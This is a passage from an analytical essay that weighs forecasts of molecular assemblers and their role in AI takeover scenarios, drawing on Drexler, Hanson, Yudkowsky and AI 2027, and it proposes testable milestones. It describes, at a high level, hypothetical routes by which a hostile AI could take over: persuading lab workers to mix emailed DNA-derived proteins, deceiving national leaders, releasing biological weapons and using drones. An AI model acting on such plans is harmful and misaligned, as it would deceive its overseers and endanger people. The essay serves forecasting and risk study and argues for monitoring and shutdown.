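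The same 10% success rate is far too low for anyone trying to skip the tests. If a machine needs ten newly designed proteins and every one has to work, the chance that they all work the first time is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Even odds would require a success rate of about 93% for each protein. Testing each part separately avoids this problem, but only if such tests are possible and the parts still work when put together.

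This matters for the scenario in which an AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories and persuades someone to mix the resulting proteins. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a critique whose author consulted Philip Moriarty, describes it as Yudkowsky's "lower bound" for what a hostile superintelligence could do. The AI could order several rounds of tests, but each round would take time and give more people a chance to notice. A superintelligence might also succeed far more often than one time in ten, so the trend in real success rates will be more informative than the rate in any one year.

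Besides binding, an assembler component would have to move, hold a reactive molecule and release it in the right place. Better protein design therefore advances the first stage of Drexler's plan but not the second, in which protein machines build machines from harder materials. A high success rate also would not show how much time AI saves on a whole project. Measuring that would require comparing the months and rounds of testing in similar projects with and without AI. The Oak Ridge system suggests that AI can also save time by operating an instrument overnight, but the microscope still has to make every move.

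### A clear vision and a short distance

Robin Hanson takes a position between dismissing the old warnings and treating the old dates as irrelevant. In *My Critique Of Drexler* he accepts much of Drexler's engineering but warns against mistaking "a clear vision" for "a short distance." He finds no argument in the engineering for a sudden arrival, beyond the fact that a finished system could do many things quickly. He points out that jets can circle the world fast, but that didn't mean the first nation with any industry could conquer it.

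The best-known successes of this kind of foresight support Hanson. Epoch AI cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Feynman, who calculated in 1959 that all the world's books would fit in a cube a two-hundredth of an inch wide. He was right about what physics allows, but his calculation gave no date. Yudkowsky and Soares compare his cube with the storage element of a modern two-terabyte memory card, which is nearly five times as wide and holds one fifty-seventh as much. If that element is a cube, it stores data about 6,000 times less densely than Feynman's, even after more than sixty years of heavy investment in making electronics smaller.

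Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how suddenly AI would advance in blog posts in late 2008, and debated it again in person in 2011. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to develop gradually, as agriculture and industry had, with each invention providing the starting point for others. Yudkowsky thought a small team might make a few discoveries and produce an AI that rewrote itself. Garfinkel writes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* that Yudkowsky suggested economic output might grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week once such an AI had nanotechnology.

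An increase of twenty orders of magnitude in a week requires about 66 doublings, or one every two and a half hours. *Nanosystems* gives nearly the same rate for factories that build more factories, so the number is not entirely arbitrary. But that rate applies to a finished system with unlimited materials, so it doesn't show how quickly anyone could build the first factory.

Yudkowsky was more cautious about nanotechnology without AI. His 2008 essay *Total Nano Domination* begins with the case for alarm. A company that writes better software still depends on suppliers for chips and electricity. A molecular factory could make its own parts and solar cells from surrounding atoms, so one group could grow without the rest of the economy. If a hundred groups were racing and one succeeded a week early, its replicators might cover the Earth before any other group had built one.

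He then gave reasons to doubt this story. Replicators are not weapons, and designing weapons takes a lot of engineering. Rivals would still have nuclear missiles. Self-replication also comes in degrees. A system might make 50%, 90% or 99% of its own parts and still need one expensive chip from outside. By the time one country had complete self-replication, others would probably be close behind. He was therefore willing to believe that progress would be smooth and give nobody a sudden advantage.

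A simple formula shows why both halves of the essay are plausible. If a factory makes a fraction *f* of its own parts, a fixed supply of bought parts supports 1/(1 − *f*) times as many factories as it would if they made none. That is twice as many at 50%, ten times as many at 90% and a hundred times as many at 99%. Most of the progress towards self-replication would therefore bring modest gains that rivals could see and copy, and the last few per cent would bring enormous ones.

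The claim that the first holder wins depends on what happens in that last stretch. Hanson's *Dreams of Autarky* (1999) listed "genie nanotech" among the dreams of a future in which parts of the economy barely depend on the rest. He thought the worldwide division of labour had made people rich and that they would not soon give it up. Yudkowsky answered in effect that a molecular factory might not need trade. But he wrote in 2008 that a week's lead might be nowhere near enough without finished weapon designs, and in the recent supplement he and Soares give the first AI a lead of "mere months." An AI that could design weapons while its factories multiplied would solve the problem of unfinished designs, so the first-holder claim is much stronger for a superintelligence than for a country.

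The missed dates support Hanson's position best, because they show that there were more steps between the design and the machine than the forecasters allowed for. But they don't show how long an AI would spend on each step. If AI made every step a hundred times faster, the 37 years from moving atoms to building with carbon would shrink to about four and a half months. Most people would call that sudden, even though the steps would still come one after another.

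The missed dates cast more doubt on estimates by people who have not tried to build an assembler. Von Ehr's plan ran into trouble within two years, once his scientists tried to place atoms where they wanted them. In 2008 Yudkowsky himself said that *Nanosystems* was properly cautious everywhere he could see except about debugging, because Drexler assumed that a broken part would fail visibly, at once and without side effects. The expectation that a superintelligence would need only a short testing phase is a similar estimate of the same stage. It may be right, but nobody has yet completed that stage, even slowly, and the last people to estimate its length without trying it guessed far too low.

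### Takeovers without assemblers

Recent scenarios rarely give a calendar year for nanotechnology. They either date it relative to the arrival of superhuman AI or have the AI take over by other means.

| Scenario or statement | Means | Date for molecular nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Epoch AI in July 2026 | None specified | Likely a year or two after a vast population of superhuman AIs begins inventing technology |
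| Main takeover story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | No general ability to manufacture with atomic precision | None needed |
| Chapter 9 of the book, where that story ends | Artificial ribosomes and tiny molecular machines, among other things | None; a best guess at technology near its physical limits |
| AI 2027 | Political influence, robots, drones and biological weapons | None; tiny, fast-copying machines are a later possibility |

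Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* that the exact technologies in chapter 9 are speculative. They are more confident that a superintelligence would get close to the physical limits somehow.

AI 2027, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes the slower route in detail. In its scenario, superhuman AIs win the trust of American and Chinese leaders, then direct human workers in special economic zones. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month, and their economy would double in about a year on its own. In mid-2030 the AI releases a dozen biological weapons and uses drones to kill the survivors. *Introducing AI 2027*, by a member of the team, calls the timeline roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

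The assembler dates provide almost no evidence about this route, because robots, drones and dangerous pathogens already exist. The open questions are how capable and hostile the AI would be and how well people would defend themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares also write that their guess about nanotechnology isn't critical to the book's argument, because they think humanity would lose to a superintelligence anyway.

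Doubts about assemblers should still lower a person's overall estimate of the chance of takeover if part of that estimate depended on assemblers. If someone puts the chance that a hostile superintelligence would take over at 40%, and 10 of those percentage points come from cases in which it could succeed only with an assembler, then doubts that halve those 10 points lower the estimate to 35%.

The larger effect is on how much warning people would get. An economy of robots that doubles every year takes ten years to grow a thousandfold, while one that doubles every two and a half hours takes about a day. An AI that relies on human workers and visible factories also has to keep people's trust for years, as the one in AI 2027 does, which gives people more chances to find out what it is doing. Someone who doubts assemblers therefore has a reason to value monitoring and the ability to shut systems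 down.

A writer who leaves out assemblers may still believe in them. One reader complained that the human-sized robots in AI 2027 made the scenario respectable at the expense of accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares still think the most likely result of building a superintelligence is that it finds some technology at least as powerful as nanotechnology. That broader claim is more likely to be true than one about assemblers, since it includes them, but it is harder to test because it doesn't specify a machine.

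### Forecasts that wait for superintelligence

A forecast of assemblers "a year or two after superhuman AI" cannot be scored until that AI exists, just as Peterson's estimate cannot be scored because nobody funded the project it was for. The forecast date for assemblers can also slip if the date for AI does. The team behind AI 2027 later put superintelligence in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The AI Futures Project calls its *AI 2040* a recommendation, not a prediction. In that scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if governments had not delayed it.

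Adding Cotra's one or two years to 2034 gives 2035 or 2036, the last years of the range Drexler set in 1986. Nobody has made this combined forecast, but it shows how a new assumption about AI can lead to the same dates as before.

Forecasts that depend on superintelligence also need to define it. If no assembler appears two years after somebody announces a superintelligence, a defender of the forecast can say it wasn't intelligent enough, just as earlier forecasters could say the funding wasn't substantial enough. Epoch AI suggests specifying the AI's abilities, number, speed and access to physical equipment, then estimating how long it would take to develop a particular technology. One of its examples is an AI that can replace a remote worker while running on a single H100, a common AI chip. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build nanotechnology within a few years,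 more intelligent ones could too. If they couldn't, the remaining disagreement would be about what the extra intelligence adds.

Some of the premises can be tested before any superintelligence exists. If laboratory experiments will soon matter little, AI predictions of their results should already be improving quickly. Yudkowsky may not accept this test, because in a later exchange with the AI researcher Paul Christiano he described his view as one in which life goes on much as usual until the end begins abruptly. Such a forecast is almost impossible to check in advance, so people would have almost no warning if it were right. Forecasters who want readers to trust their intervals should therefore put dates and probabilities on intermediate steps.

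The milestones below would serve for both human and AI research. The thresholds are proposals, and another round number would often do as well.

| Milestone | Test | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting reactions | An AI predicts the success rates of 20 untried tip reactions, and at least 18 fall within ten percentage points of the result | Shows that calculation can replace many experiments |
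| Designing a machine without trial and error | An AI designs a working machine from ten new proteins, and at least half of its first ten designs work | Tests whether the AI can skip rounds of testing |
| Moving from soft to hard machines | A machine made of protein or DNA builds a covalent solid of 1,000 atoms to order | Completes the step that Jones doubted |
| Reliable building | A machine makes 10,000 placements, corrects its own errors and leaves none in the product | Tests debugging, which Yudkowsky thought Drexler had underestimated |
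| Making its own parts | A system makes 90% of its components, by cost, from simple feedstock | Gives early warning of self-replication |
| Fast growth | A system makes its own mass in working copies within a month | Shows whether a short lead could become decisive |

A useful forecast would give a probability for each milestone by a calendar year, and another for a fixed time after the AI condition is met. For example, a forecast might give a 50% chance that a protein machine will build a covalent solid to order within two years of a million AIs each matching a top professional at any remote job. An independent group would have to decide when the two years began. Someone who expects a full assembler in that time should give each intermediate step at least as high a probability as the assembler, except for any steps they expect the AI to bypass, which they should name.
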